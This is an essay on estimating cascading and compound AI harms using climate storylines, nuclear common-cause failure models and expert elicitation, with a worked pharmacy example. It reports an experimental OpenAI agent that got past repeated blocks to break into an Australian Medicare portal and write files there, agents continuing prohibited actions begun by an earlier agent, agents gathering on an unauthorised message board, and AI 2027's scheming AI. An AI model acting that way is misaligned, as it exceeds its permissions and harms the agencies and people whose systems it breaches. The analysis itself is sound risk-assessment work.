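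The computer crashes and the disruption to Delta's flights need different remedies. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages, so a faulty one should crash fewer computers before anyone notices. That won't help Delta if a snowstorm overwhelms the same crew-tracking tool. A better tool would have shortened the disruption to flights, but it wouldn't have prevented the crashes.

### Experiments on AI agents

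Several experiments have measured how errors spread among AI agents, usually by planting an error and tracking it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, come closest to separating a shared cause from a cascade. Their agents answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agents filled six roles, and the researchers tested six ways of connecting them, such as a sequence, a debate and a vote, with three Qwen models. The researchers gave a factual error either to every agent that read the shared input or to only one agent.

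Averaged over the six arrangements, the shared error reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the error at one agent reduced it by only about 2 to 4 points. When the other agents had correct information, they evidently stopped most single errors from reaching the final answer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a shared error enters the system in more places, but errors in shared inputs do the same in real use. For teams like these, checking the common source of information probably matters more than checking each message between agents.

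Yu and colleagues also tried to predict the damage by measuring how much an error in each agent's input changed its output, then combining these measurements along the links between agents. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of conditions was about 0.84, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a model that went straight from the planted error to the final output. Predictions of the size of the change improved much less, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. So the method looks useful for finding the most vulnerable arrangement, but it doesn't yet provide failure probabilities for a risk assessment.

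The experiment by Niu and colleagues measures something very close to R. Six copies of the model grok-4.3 worked on 36 made-up tasks, each with two possible answers. The researchers planted a false answer in one copy and counted how many of its immediate neighbours accepted it. The average was 0.67 when each copy had two neighbours, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. A third of the neighbours accepted the error in all three setups, so the extra spread came entirely from having more neighbours.

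That third resulted from the experiment's design. Each agent had private information with a stated reliability, and the false answer had a stated reliability of 80%. In all 420 decisions, the model followed whichever source was more reliable. Two of the six agents had private information below 80%, so only those two could be persuaded. This also explains why the error never spread to the whole group, although the count was above 1. In the 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, it reached a third of the other agents with either four or five links. Niu and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following, and it gives no estimate of how readily agents accept errors in ordinary work.

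In their theory, agents with fewer links spread fewer errors but also have fewer opinions to compare. In one example, agents that are each right 65% of the time need to hear from 16 others before a majority vote is right 90% of the time. If agents accept errors too readily, 16 links are enough to push R above 1, so no network can reach 90% accuracy without R exceeding 1. The vote calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent, but models tend to fail together, so agents would probably need more than 16 links, which makes the conflict worse.

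Errors can also shrink as they pass between agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire, and each agent revised the earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272 between the first agent and the last. Only 7.3% of the claims they tracked got worse from one agent to the next, while 54.6% were corrected or weakened. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents also deleted or wrongly changed true statements.

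This result is weaker evidence of correction than it looks. The published averages for each model match the averages for each position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 was always first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama last. Llama may simply make fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, whatever text it is given. Running the chains in different orders would separate the effect of the model from the effect of its position.

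*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger number. It compares single agents with teams of up to four across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work due to coordination failures. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, and the error-growth measure did not significantly predict performance after accounting for other factors. Agents that work separately also can't pass errors to each other, so 17.2 is not an estimate of R.

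In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested one step of a possible cascade of harmful behaviour rather than factual mistakes. Agents continued 20 tasks in which an earlier agent appeared to have begun something prohibited. Depending on the model, they carried out the prohibited action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% when they started the tasks from scratch. A low rate of spontaneous misbehaviour therefore doesn't guarantee a low R. The researchers used a modified model to write the prohibited beginnings, and did not test whether the behaviour would pass to a third agent.

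Wu and colleagues also discuss reports that OpenAI agents with separate tasks gathered on an unauthorised message board. Some agents may have told others about the board, which would be a cascade. Alternatively, they may have found it independently because they had similar instructions, which would be a shared cause. Their gathering there fits both explanations, and distinguishing between them would require records of who communicated with whom.

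Three other papers on AI cascades contain no measurements. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, divide AI systems into 11 layers, from hardware to groups of agents, and describe how a fault in one could spread to others. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, propose checkpoints between layers, where a person would review any low-confidence output. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, sort the risks of people working with AI into six groups, such as misplaced trust and loss of skill, and suggest how one could lead to another. An assessor can use these papers to decide which arrows to draw in a Bayesian network, but will need other sources for the probabilities.

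### Where the probabilities come from

Climate researchers also find cascades hard to quantify. *Common cascade risk models and how to build them* (Hill, Gibson and Pickford, 2023) found 13 studies that modelled cascades from real natural hazards. Eight relied mainly on records of past events, three on simulations and two on interviews with experts. One simulation, of Hurricane Michael in 2018, used data on power lines, roads, hospitals and mobile phone masts, along with outage reports.

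A heatwave can cause a power failure that makes people ill. Weather stations record the heat, electricity companies know when and where the power failed, and hospitals record admissions. Researchers can compare illness in districts that lost power with illness in equally hot districts that did not. This provides an estimate of the link between power loss and illness, though it doesn't prove causation, since the districts may differ in other ways.

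The evidence usually gets weaker further along the chain. Hill and colleagues cite the Russian heatwave, drought and fires of 2010, which destroyed 17% of the country's wheat harvest. Russia banned wheat exports and international prices rose sharply. Those links are fairly easy to document. Hill and colleagues also link the price rise to political unrest and the Arab Spring, but as only one of many factors.

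Published research can suggest links without showing how strong they are. In *AI Driven Discovery of Bio Ecological Mediation in Cascading Heatwave Risks*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract causal claims from the abstracts of 8,111 papers and joined them into a map. For example, the map connects power failures during heatwaves with overloaded emergency care. It contains 661 links from physical hazards to living things and 265 from physical hazards directly to the economy. The researchers interpret this difference as a sign that biological systems amplify the damage, but it could equally mean that scientists have published more about heat and health.

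In AI cascades, the later links are often easier to measure. A hospital already records when a ward runs out of a drug and when doctors postpone treatments, but it may not record which orders an AI model wrote, whether the pharmacist changed them, or which other systems used the result. Recording these would let the hospital estimate the first probabilities in its event tree from its own data.

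## Building storylines of compound AI harm

Better records help with failures that happen often, but there is almost nothing to count when a harm has happened only once or never. Climate researchers write storylines for events this rare. They take one event, work out how it came about, and ask how much worse or better it would have been if one thing had been different.

### How the method works

*Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the method with a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. A cold front brought two days of heavy snow. A warm front then arrived with an atmospheric river (a long, narrow band of very moist air), which brought heavy rain while the fresh snow was melting. Floods and mudflows blocked roads and a tunnel.

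An analyst first chooses an event like this one and establishes its causal chain, here from snow to warm rain to meltwater to mudflow. The analyst then holds some conditions fixed, such as the winds that drove the moist air against the mountains, changes another, such as the temperature, and compares the impacts. Warmer air carries more moisture, so the same winds would bring more water. If the event happened in winter instead of autumn, frozen ground would absorb less water, which would make flooding worse, but colder snow would melt less.

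Some studies quantify the comparison. In July 2012 a cloudburst flooded the Russian town of Krymsk, near the Black Sea, and killed about 170 people. Meredith, Semenov and colleagues (2015), in *Crucial role of Black Sea warming in amplifying the 2012 Krymsk precipitation extreme*, simulated the storm in a regional model detailed enough to represent storm clouds directly. They kept the large-scale weather the same and changed the sea temperature. With the warm sea of 2012, the model produced more than four times as much rain as with the cooler sea of the early 1980s. A coarser model, which only approximates storm clouds, gave a response that Shepherd and colleagues describe as physically implausible, so the result depends on a model that represents the important link properly. The result also applies only to that weather pattern and doesn't measure how often the pattern occurs.

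Researchers can also use storylines to separate what they know well from what they don't. Zappa and Shepherd did this for European winters in *Storylines of atmospheric circulation change for European regional climate impact assessment*. They held global warming fixed and varied two distant influences that climate models disagree about: how much extra the tropics warm, and whether the ring of winds high above the Arctic gets stronger. Mediterranean rainfall fell most, and central European winds rose most, when the tropics warmed a lot and the ring strengthened. The gap between the storylines was as large as the effect of several degrees of global warming, and averaging the models would have hidden it.

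A storyline differs from a forecast because nobody estimates its probability in advance. It need not be a worst case. Shepherd and colleagues describe a study of the Upper Colorado River in which researchers and water managers chose storylines from inside the range of available climate simulations rather than from its edge. The Swiss civil protection office writes three storylines of differing severity for each kind of disaster. Unlike a free narrative, a storyline must have a mechanism for each link, and others must be able to check that mechanism.

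Sillmann, Shepherd and colleagues (2021), in *Event-Based Storylines to Address Climate Risk*, connect storylines to the stress tests that emergency planners already use. A bank or a hospital can test itself against an event without knowing how likely the event is. They add that an explanation can be conditional, taking some conditions as given without accounting for every cause. This is useful for compound events because a storyline can include whatever combination of conditions produced the damage, without the long record needed to fit a copula.

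### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The incident is a good subject for a storyline because both the company and the government have published accounts of it.

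*How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the company's account, and *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes it at length. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding the answer. It then gained non-public access to the portal and searched technical information and source code for the figure.

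The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) gives the government's version. Anthony Albanese said the agent had met repeated blocks, found a way around them and written files to the server. There was no evidence at that point that it had reached personal information or the agency's wider network. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregate statistics.

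Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the most detailed timeline, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Albanese dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in California when it happened.

| Date in 2026 (eastern Australia) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then gets into the Medicare portal |
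| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after reviewing old training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber security centre |
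| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |

At least three conditions had to coincide for the breach to happen. The model had a question it couldn't easily answer from published data, it had live internet access without the full safeguards, and the portal had a flaw. The delay came after the breach and left Services Australia unaware of the flaw for nearly three months.

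The record has gaps. OpenAI reported in an email of 10 September that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but the statement Gibson quotes from less than three weeks later lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review in November but did not release the findings. An assessor would also want to know why nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach in June, and whether anyone else had already found the flaw.

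### Changing one condition at a time

The cases below are counterfactuals. Each keeps the documented sequence and changes one condition.

**Counterfactual: earlier notification.** Services Australia confirmed the flaw 88 days after the breach. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, 29 more before it sent the email, and 5 before the agency confirmed the flaw. Setting one of these delays to zero and keeping the others gives:

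| Case | Days from breach to confirmation |
| --- | --- |
| What happened | 88 |
| Counterfactual: OpenAI documents the breach at once | 34 |
| Counterfactual: OpenAI emails as soon as it has documented the breach | 59 |
| Counterfactual: Services Australia confirms the flaw at once | 83 |

Public criticism has focused on the late email, and OpenAI has apologised for how it handled the incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating first. But a prompt email would have removed only a third of the delay, because OpenAI took so long to notice. These changes would have shortened the time in which somebody else could have used the flaw, but none of them would have prevented the breach.

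In one counterfactual, the portal's server holds individual medical records, and the agent reads some of them while looking for its figure. The delay would then matter much more, because patients can't take precautions against a breach they haven't heard about. Services Australia holds information on about 27.5 million people, according to the ANAO, Australia's national audit office. The record doesn't support a breach of that size, because nobody has reported a path from the statistics portal to those records. The agent was also looking for an average, and nothing suggests it would have sold or published what it found. A careful version would involve a few thousand records in OpenAI's logs, which is serious enough to test how the agency would respond.

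This counterfactual is plausible partly because the agent had tried earlier that morning to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The institute's controls blocked that attempt, so it did not add to the damage.

OpenAI's models reached four Australian sites by different routes, including those of a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. The material they obtained from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public. The shared cause was therefore on OpenAI's side, in models that had internet access and too few restrictions. In a counterfactual storyline, all four sites run the same faulty software. Fixing one would leave the others exposed, and the email to Services Australia would help the other three only if somebody passed it on. If each agency had an independent 90% chance of fixing the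 flaw within a week, the chance that all four would do so is only 66%. If one supplier maintained the software for all of them, a single fix might be enough. OpenAI says it has since tightened network restrictions and expanded monitoring, which would help whether or not the sites share a flaw.

On 24 April 2026 a fault at Services Australia cut doctors off from electronic prescriptions and Medicare claims for at least three hours, according to the notices in MediRecords' *Services Australia System Degradation* (2026). In a counterfactual storyline where the same fault occurred at the time of the breach, the two events would hardly have affected each other, because few clinics are open at 4 am and doctors don't need the statistics portal to write prescriptions.

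If the outage had happened on 14 September, while the agency's security staff were checking OpenAI's report, it could have mattered more. The staff might have had to choose between restoring prescriptions and investigating the portal. They might also have suspected that the intruder had caused the outage, and shut down other systems as a precaution. That would make the events a cascade rather than a coincidence, but it depends on a decision nobody had to make in September, so the record can't show how likely it is.

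Changing one condition at a time can miss what two changes would do together. Earlier notification would have made little difference to the actual damage, because the data were aggregate statistics. If the server had held personal records, early notification could have reduced the damage a great deal. So after the single changes, the analyst should try the pairs of changes that seem most likely to worsen each other's effects. Other pairs hardly matter. For example, a 4 am outage would do only slightly more damage if four portals had the flaw.

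### Objections to storylines

#### People choose vivid cases

Shepherd and colleagues acknowledge that storylines can seem anecdotal, but argue that vividness is useful because people respond to events more readily than to statistics. In 1995 a government report identified New York's subway as highly vulnerable to a hurricane's storm surge. The city still opened a $550 million station at the southern tip of Manhattan in 2009 without substantial flood protection, and Hurricane Sandy flooded it three years later. But similar studies, which simulated particular storms, did influence emergency plans. Before Sandy arrived, staff removed signal equipment from tunnels that were likely to flood. Most of the subway was running again within a week, instead of the month it might otherwise have taken.

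Vividness makes a storyline persuasive, but it doesn't help an assessor choose the right one. Choosing is harder for AI than for weather because the incident data are patchy. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters wrote about it. An assessor who builds storylines only from public incidents will therefore prepare for the kinds of failure that companies disclose or journalists discover.

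The climate researchers' recommendation to start from a vulnerability or a decision and work backwards is a better reply here. An agency could list the services it can't do without for a day, regardless of which incidents reached the news, then write a storyline for how each might fail, including the dull ones.

#### There is no probability

Leaving out the probability is deliberate. Sillmann and colleagues want to focus on whether an event is plausible. Shepherd and colleagues suggest rough categories, such as events similar to at least one that has happened somewhere in the world. Insurers do something similar when they calculate the losses from a past storm, or a modified version of it, without using its probability.

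This carries over well to stress tests, because a security team can measure how long it takes to act on an email in a public inbox without knowing how often such emails will arrive. It is less useful for spending decisions, because an agency that can afford either better monitoring or a backup for prescriptions, but not both, needs some idea of which failure is more likely.

Lloyd and Oreskes (2018), in *Climate Change Attribution*, defend storylines on different grounds. The usual way to study the role of climate change in extreme weather is to compare how likely a type of event is with and without climate change. Supporters of storylines wanted to ask instead how much climate change had worsened a particular storm, and many specialists objected that this lowered scientific standards. Lloyd and Oreskes reply that neither method is right or wrong in itself. Scientists who demand strong evidence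 before reporting an effect will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real effects, and which mistake is worse depends on the context. A community deciding whether to strengthen a flood wall may prefer a false alarm to a missed warning.

OpenAI faced a version of this choice in August. It could send an incomplete warning that might turn out to be wrong, or wait until it knew more. Let p be the probability that the warning is correct, L the loss that acting on it would prevent, and C the cost of responding. Ignoring any other costs, a warning is worthwhile if

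p × L > C

If checking a report costs an agency $20,000 and could prevent a loss of $10 million, a warning is worthwhile when it has more than a 0.2% chance of being correct. By mid-August, OpenAI presumably had enough evidence to put the chance much higher than that.

The argument doesn't always favour warning, though. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If it had wrongly flagged one run in a million and OpenAI had reported every flag, each billion runs would have produced 1,000 false alarms, and agencies might have stopped reading the emails. The formula also contains the probability p, so the argument about false alarms can justify acting on a rough estimate of p, or on a lower limit for it, but can't replace p.

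#### Hindsight makes the chain look inevitable

In 2025, the email going to a public inbox would have been one of thousands of possible problems. Planning for it seems obvious only now that we know it happened. Shepherd and colleagues address this by treating the past as one of several ways that events could have gone. They cite Woo and Johnson, who suggest using historical disasters to explore events that haven't happened yet.

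They also describe an exercise that avoids hindsight. Managers draw cards describing weather events and discuss what each event would do to their infrastructure, without knowing which cards are still to come. van den Hurk and colleagues likewise suggest using storylines to train emergency services. An agency could use the Medicare timeline this way by giving staff only what Services Australia knew at each point, starting with an email about a "security vulnerability". If staff escalate it within an hour, the real delay was probably avoidable. If several teams leave it until the next day, the problem is more likely to be the procedure than the people on duty. This way of avoiding hindsight works as well for AI as for weather, provided the participants haven't already read about the incident.

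#### Causal knowledge is weaker for AI

The Krymsk researchers could rely on well-tested physics when they cooled the Black Sea in their model. Researchers have no equally well-tested theory for building a storyline about an AI agent, or for simulating a person such as a tired lawyer.

In *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information*, Shepherd (2019) argues that the usual statements of confidence work for the global effects of heat and moisture but not for changes in atmospheric circulation, which are highly uncertain. Researchers can handle the uncertain part by writing several storylines for it. The same division is possible for AI harms. In the Medicare case, the delays can be calculated from dated records with simple arithmetic. The agent's behaviour and the staff's reactions are much less certain, so each needs several versions.

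This reply is only partly convincing. A storm has to conserve energy and moisture, which rules out many stories about it even when its track is highly uncertain. Very little constrains a story about how an agency would react to two emergencies at once, so a plausible story is weak evidence of what the agency would do.

Developers can make up for some of this by testing the actual AI system. OpenAI could run the same model on a closed copy of the portal, give it the same question 1,000 times, and add one safeguard at a time. That would measure how often the agent breaks in and how much each safeguard helps. It would be closer to the Krymsk experiment than anything in the public record, although a model might behave differently if it could tell that the portal was a copy. Services Australia can run the exercise with other staff, though it can't rerun its own week in September.

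### AI 2027 by the same standards

The best-known recent AI scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research during 2027. Late that year, staff find evidence that the most advanced system is working against them. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps using the system to stay ahead of China, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and replaces the system with a safer one, and humanity survives.

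A storyline should be plausible, relevant to its context and informative about risk, according to *Climate impact storylines for assessing socio-economic responses to remote events*. *AI 2027* does fairly well on plausibility. It is unusually explicit about its causal chain, with supporting papers on questions such as how quickly AI could speed up its own development. Its creators also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, which resemble the deck of cards. But many links in that chain concern systems that did not exist when they wrote it, so they had far less to check them against than someone who starts from a documented breach.

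It is also a forecast, since its creators present it as their best guess about the future. A forecast this long and detailed is very unlikely to come true as written. If twenty links each have a 90% chance of occurring, given the ones before, the chance that all of them occur is only 12%. This matters for a forecast but not for a storyline, whose purpose is to show how one thing could lead to another. Readers could also easily take the dates more seriously than the mechanism. But people can check a forecast against events, which is harder to do with a storyline.

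The two endings come closest to the climate method because they share a history and split at a single decision. But much else changes after the split. In the ending where humanity survives, the government moves most of the rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain, and researchers succeed in making a much more capable system safe. The comparison therefore can't show how much slowing down would achieve by itself. A third ending, in which the company slows down and the safety research fails anyway, would be more informative for a government deciding whether a slowdown is enough.

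## Choosing a method and reporting a range

A storyline can start from a single event, while a copula needs hundreds of observations. The choice of method therefore depends largely on the evidence an assessor has.

| Evidence | Method | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the marginal probabilities | Fréchet bounds | Quoting the figure for independence as the best guess |
| Marginal probabilities and some knowledge of shared causes | A shared-cause model, such as the beta-factor model | Borrowing the strength of the shared cause from a different kind of system |
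| Many joint observations | A copula, or a simple count if outcomes are yes or no | Trusting the formula beyond the data |
| A known mechanism, few events, and a rough probability for each link | A causal network | Leaving out a cause that affects several links |
| A known mechanism and no basis for probabilities | A storyline | Treating a vivid account as a likely one |

An assessment can use several of these methods. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* argues that estimates give an incomplete picture of risk without scenarios, which can't support decisions about trade-offs on their own. The bounds are always worth calculating because they need no extra data.

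Suppose an online pharmacy uses an AI system to answer customers' questions about medicines. Before an answer goes out, it has to pass an automatic filter, a second AI model and a pharmacist. Each check misses 5% of harmful answers. The AI writes 1,000 harmful answers a year, and the pharmacy wants to know how many will get past all three checks.

### Bounds from the marginal probabilities

Let A, B and C be the events that the filter, the second model and the pharmacist miss a harmful answer. Every answer that gets past all three is one that the filter missed, so the joint probability can't be higher than P(A). The same is true of the other two checks, which gives an upper bound:

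P(A and B and C) ≤ the smallest of P(A), P(B) and P(C)

The lower bound comes from the answers that the checks catch. Each harmful answer either gets past all three checks or is caught by at least one. The probability that at least one check catches it can't be higher than the sum of the three separate probabilities, because the sum counts an answer twice if two checks catch it. So

P(A and B and C) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P(A)) + (1 − P(B)) + (1 − P(C))] = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − 2

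If this is negative, the lower bound is zero. These are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet.

For the pharmacy, the joint probability has a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of 5%, or 50 harmful answers a year. If the checks were independent, it would be 5% × 5% × 5%, or 0.0125%, which is one harmful answer every eight years.

The marginal probabilities can't narrow this range, because both ends are possible. All three checks might miss exactly the same answers, or the filter might miss only dose errors, which the pharmacist always catches. The lower bound rises above zero only when the checks are very poor. For example, three checks that each miss 80% of harmful answers must together let at least 40% through.

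The upper bound depends only on the best check, so adding more checks that each miss 5% would leave it unchanged.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. A reactor may have two or three pumps for the same job, and a single cause, such as debris in the water or a maintenance mistake, can disable all of them. The beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables every component in the group, and that the rest are independent. If each of three checks misses a share p of harmful answers, then approximately

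P(all three miss) = β × p + [(1 − β) × p]³

| β | From the shared cause | From independent misses | Total | Harmful answers per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0125% | 0.0125% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.012% | 0.06% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 1% | 0.006% | 1.0% | 10 |
| 100% | 5% | 0 | 5% | 50 |

A shared cause lets through as many answers as coincidence does when β is only 0.25%, meaning one miss in 400 comes from the shared cause. At any higher β, it lets through more.

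The model is still in use. The NRC's *Handbook Vol. 1*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists it beside two more detailed models. One of these, the alpha-factor model, records how many components failed in each event. For a pair of pumps, suppose n₁ events disabled one pump and n₂ disabled both. Each double event contains two pump failures, so

β = 2n₂ / (n₁ + 2n₂)

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the US estimates. In groups of two motor-driven pumps, about 1.07% of failure-to-start events disable both pumps, which makes β about 2%. The share depends on the cause, and is about 3.5% for environmental causes such as debris or extreme temperatures.

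These estimates draw on records from the whole US nuclear industry, which had 405 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020. In 69 of them, every component in the group failed. The rate fell from about 33 events a year to about three over that period. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that having so few failures will make future estimates harder.

Some equipment has almost no data on common-cause failures. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) reports that only five US plants have two or more turbine-driven pumps in a particular backup cooling system, and that those pumps had no such failures in 15 years. The analysts start from a general estimate based on other equipment, called a prior, and adjust it as data come in. Because there was almost no data to adjust it, the published figure for these pumps is more or less the prior.

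Borrowing like this can go wrong because equipment differs. Ma and colleagues report that priors for pumps alone are 40% to 70% lower than the general ones, while those for strainers, which keep debris out of the water, are two to three times higher. In Britain, analysts have relied less on counts. Rowlands and El-Shanawany say in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* that analysts there normally set β for gas-cooled reactors by the Unified Partial Method. In this method, they score a system's defences against shared failures, such as the physical separation of components, and convert the scores into a β.

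The pharmacy shouldn't use the 2% figure from the pumps. Hossain and colleagues tested leading AI judges, whose shared errors correspond to a β of about 60%. If that β applied to all three of the pharmacy's checks, about 3% of harmful answers would get through. The pharmacy's β is probably lower, since one of its checks is a person and another is a filter, but nobody has measured it.

The model can also overstate the danger, because it assumes that a shared cause makes every check fail. Suppose 20% of each check's misses are shared, 15% with only one other check (split equally between the other two) and 5% with both. About 0.3% of harmful answers would then get past all three checks, instead of 1%. The nuclear data suggest that such partial failures are common, since only about a sixth of the common-cause events were complete failures.

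If the assessor already knows about a shared component, they should model it as a separate event. Ma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shared failure in the digital control systems of nuclear plants. Two copies of the same software may fail together, which a parameter like β can describe. But if one digital system controls several pumps, its failure disables them all, and the analyst should include that connection explicitly. Likewise, if the pharmacy's filter and second model run on the same cloud service, the assessor should estimate how often the service fails and what happens to unchecked answers when it does.

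### The measurement that narrows the range most

The pharmacy needs to know how the other two checks perform on the answers the first one misses. More precise miss rates would hardly help, because even if it learned that every check misses exactly 5%, the range would still be zero to 5%.

The pharmacy could run its filter on 2,000 harmful test answers and give the 100 or so that the filter misses to the second model and the pharmacist. The other 1,900 can't get past all three checks, so the pharmacy doesn't need to pay a pharmacist to read them. The pharmacist should see the 100 mixed in with many harmless answers, because someone who knows that every answer is harmful will catch more than usual.

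The table gives 95% ranges for several possible results, taking the filter's miss rate as exactly 5%.

| Further evidence | Harmful answers that get past all three checks |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 to 5% |
| Exact miss rates for all three checks | 0 to 5% |
| The second model misses 10 of the 100, and nobody tests the pharmacist | 0 to about 0.9% |
| None of the 100 gets past both other checks | 0 to 0.15% |
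| 20 of the 100 get past both other checks | about 0.6% to 1.5% |

This test easily distinguishes a β of 20%, which would mean about 20 joint misses among the 100, from a β of 1%, which would mean about one. It can't distinguish 1% from independence, because zero joint misses would be unsurprising in either case. As with the planted court citations, the test answers also have to resemble the AI's real errors.

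The pharmacy has an advantage over the nuclear industry because it can create joint failures itself in a few days, while nuclear operators had to wait 24 years for them to occur.

### Asking experts about dependence

Sometimes a test isn't possible, perhaps because one of the checks doesn't exist yet. The assessor can then ask experts for conditional probabilities:

- Of 100 harmful answers that the filter missed, how many would the second model also miss?
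- Of 100 harmful answers that both missed, how many would the pharmacist also miss?

An expert who thinks the checks are independent should answer 5% to both questions. If the answers are instead 20% and 30%, the chain rule gives a 0.3% probability that all three checks fail (5% × 20% × 30%). Asking directly how often all three fail would be worse, because people tend to overestimate the probability that several things happen together.

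The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six ways of asking people about dependence and found that asking for a correlation was the most accurate. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in their review *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, report that conditional probabilities came fourth for accuracy in that study and were among the worst for consistency, while joint probabilities were the least accurate. The participants in the 2000 study were MBA students with some statistical training, and they judged relationships such as those between height and weight or between share prices.

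Other studies had different results. One found that even trained statisticians have trouble estimating correlations from a scatterplot. In another, 14 experts assessed air pollution using two versions of a model. The three most accurate experts had estimated correlations directly, but estimating conditional probabilities gave better results on average. The researchers drew no firm conclusion.

Conditional probabilities still seem the better choice for checks that either catch an answer or miss it. A 20% conditional miss rate is four times the rate under independence but corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16. Conditional probabilities can also be used directly in the chain rule, and the pharmacy can test them later.

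The assessor can make the task easier. Werner and colleagues note that asking about frequencies, as in "of 100 answers", helped people with single probabilities, though there is less evidence about dependence. In one experiment, people's conditional probabilities improved a lot when they had a table of joint probabilities to fill in. For the filter and the second model, an expert could divide 10,000 harmful answers like this:

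| | Second model misses | Second model catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Filter misses** | 100 | 400 |
| **Filter catches** | 400 | 9,100 |

Each check misses 500 of the 10,000, so once the expert fills in one cell of the table, the other three follow. The table also helps prevent confusion between the probability of B given A and that of A given B. These are equal here because the two miss rates are the same. If the filter missed 5% and the second model missed 10%, an expert who said that the second model misses half of what the filter misses would have to agree that the filter misses a quarter of what the second model misses.

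If the checks produce scores, the assessor can also ask the expert about extremes. Teaching slides from the University of Bristol (2013) suggest asking for the probability that one quantity is above its 95th percentile, given that another is above its own 95th percentile. An answer of 5% means independence. Comparing this answer with the answer to the same question about the median helps to show whether the expert believes in tail dependence, and therefore which copula families to consider.

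Words are easier for experts than numbers, but they can hide large assumptions. Analysts of human error use a scale from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which turns a verbal rating into a conditional probability:

P(B, given A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1)

K is 19 for low dependence, 6 for medium and 1 for high. If the pharmacy used the same rating for both steps, the joint probability would be about 0.05% for low dependence, 0.17% for medium and 1.4% for high. Even the low rating gives almost four times the joint probability under independence. The effect is much larger for a very good check. If the pharmacist missed only 0.1% of harmful answers overall, a low rating would raise the pharmacist's miss rate to about 5% for harmful answers that the second model had missed.

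The assessor should ask several experts. Werner and colleagues describe a study in which averaging more people's estimates of a correlation reduced the error, and averaging only the most accurate people's estimates reduced it further. To find out who is accurate, the assessor can include some questions with known answers, such as how often two models in a published benchmark fail together. The report should give the individual estimates as well as the average, because if one expert answers 10 and another answers 60, the disagreement matters more than the average of 35.

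### What a report should state

A reader should be able to repeat the calculation and see which assumption matters most. The pharmacy's report, written before it runs the joint test, might contain these five entries:

- **Event:** an answer that two independent pharmacists would judge dangerous gets past all three checks and reaches a customer. The probability is per harmful answer.
- **Source of each marginal:** the miss rates of the filter and the second model come from separate sets of 2,000 test answers. The pharmacist's comes from errors planted during ordinary shifts.
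- **Dependence assumption:** between 1% and 20% of each check's misses have a cause that defeats all three. This is a judgement, because nobody has run the three checks on the same answers.
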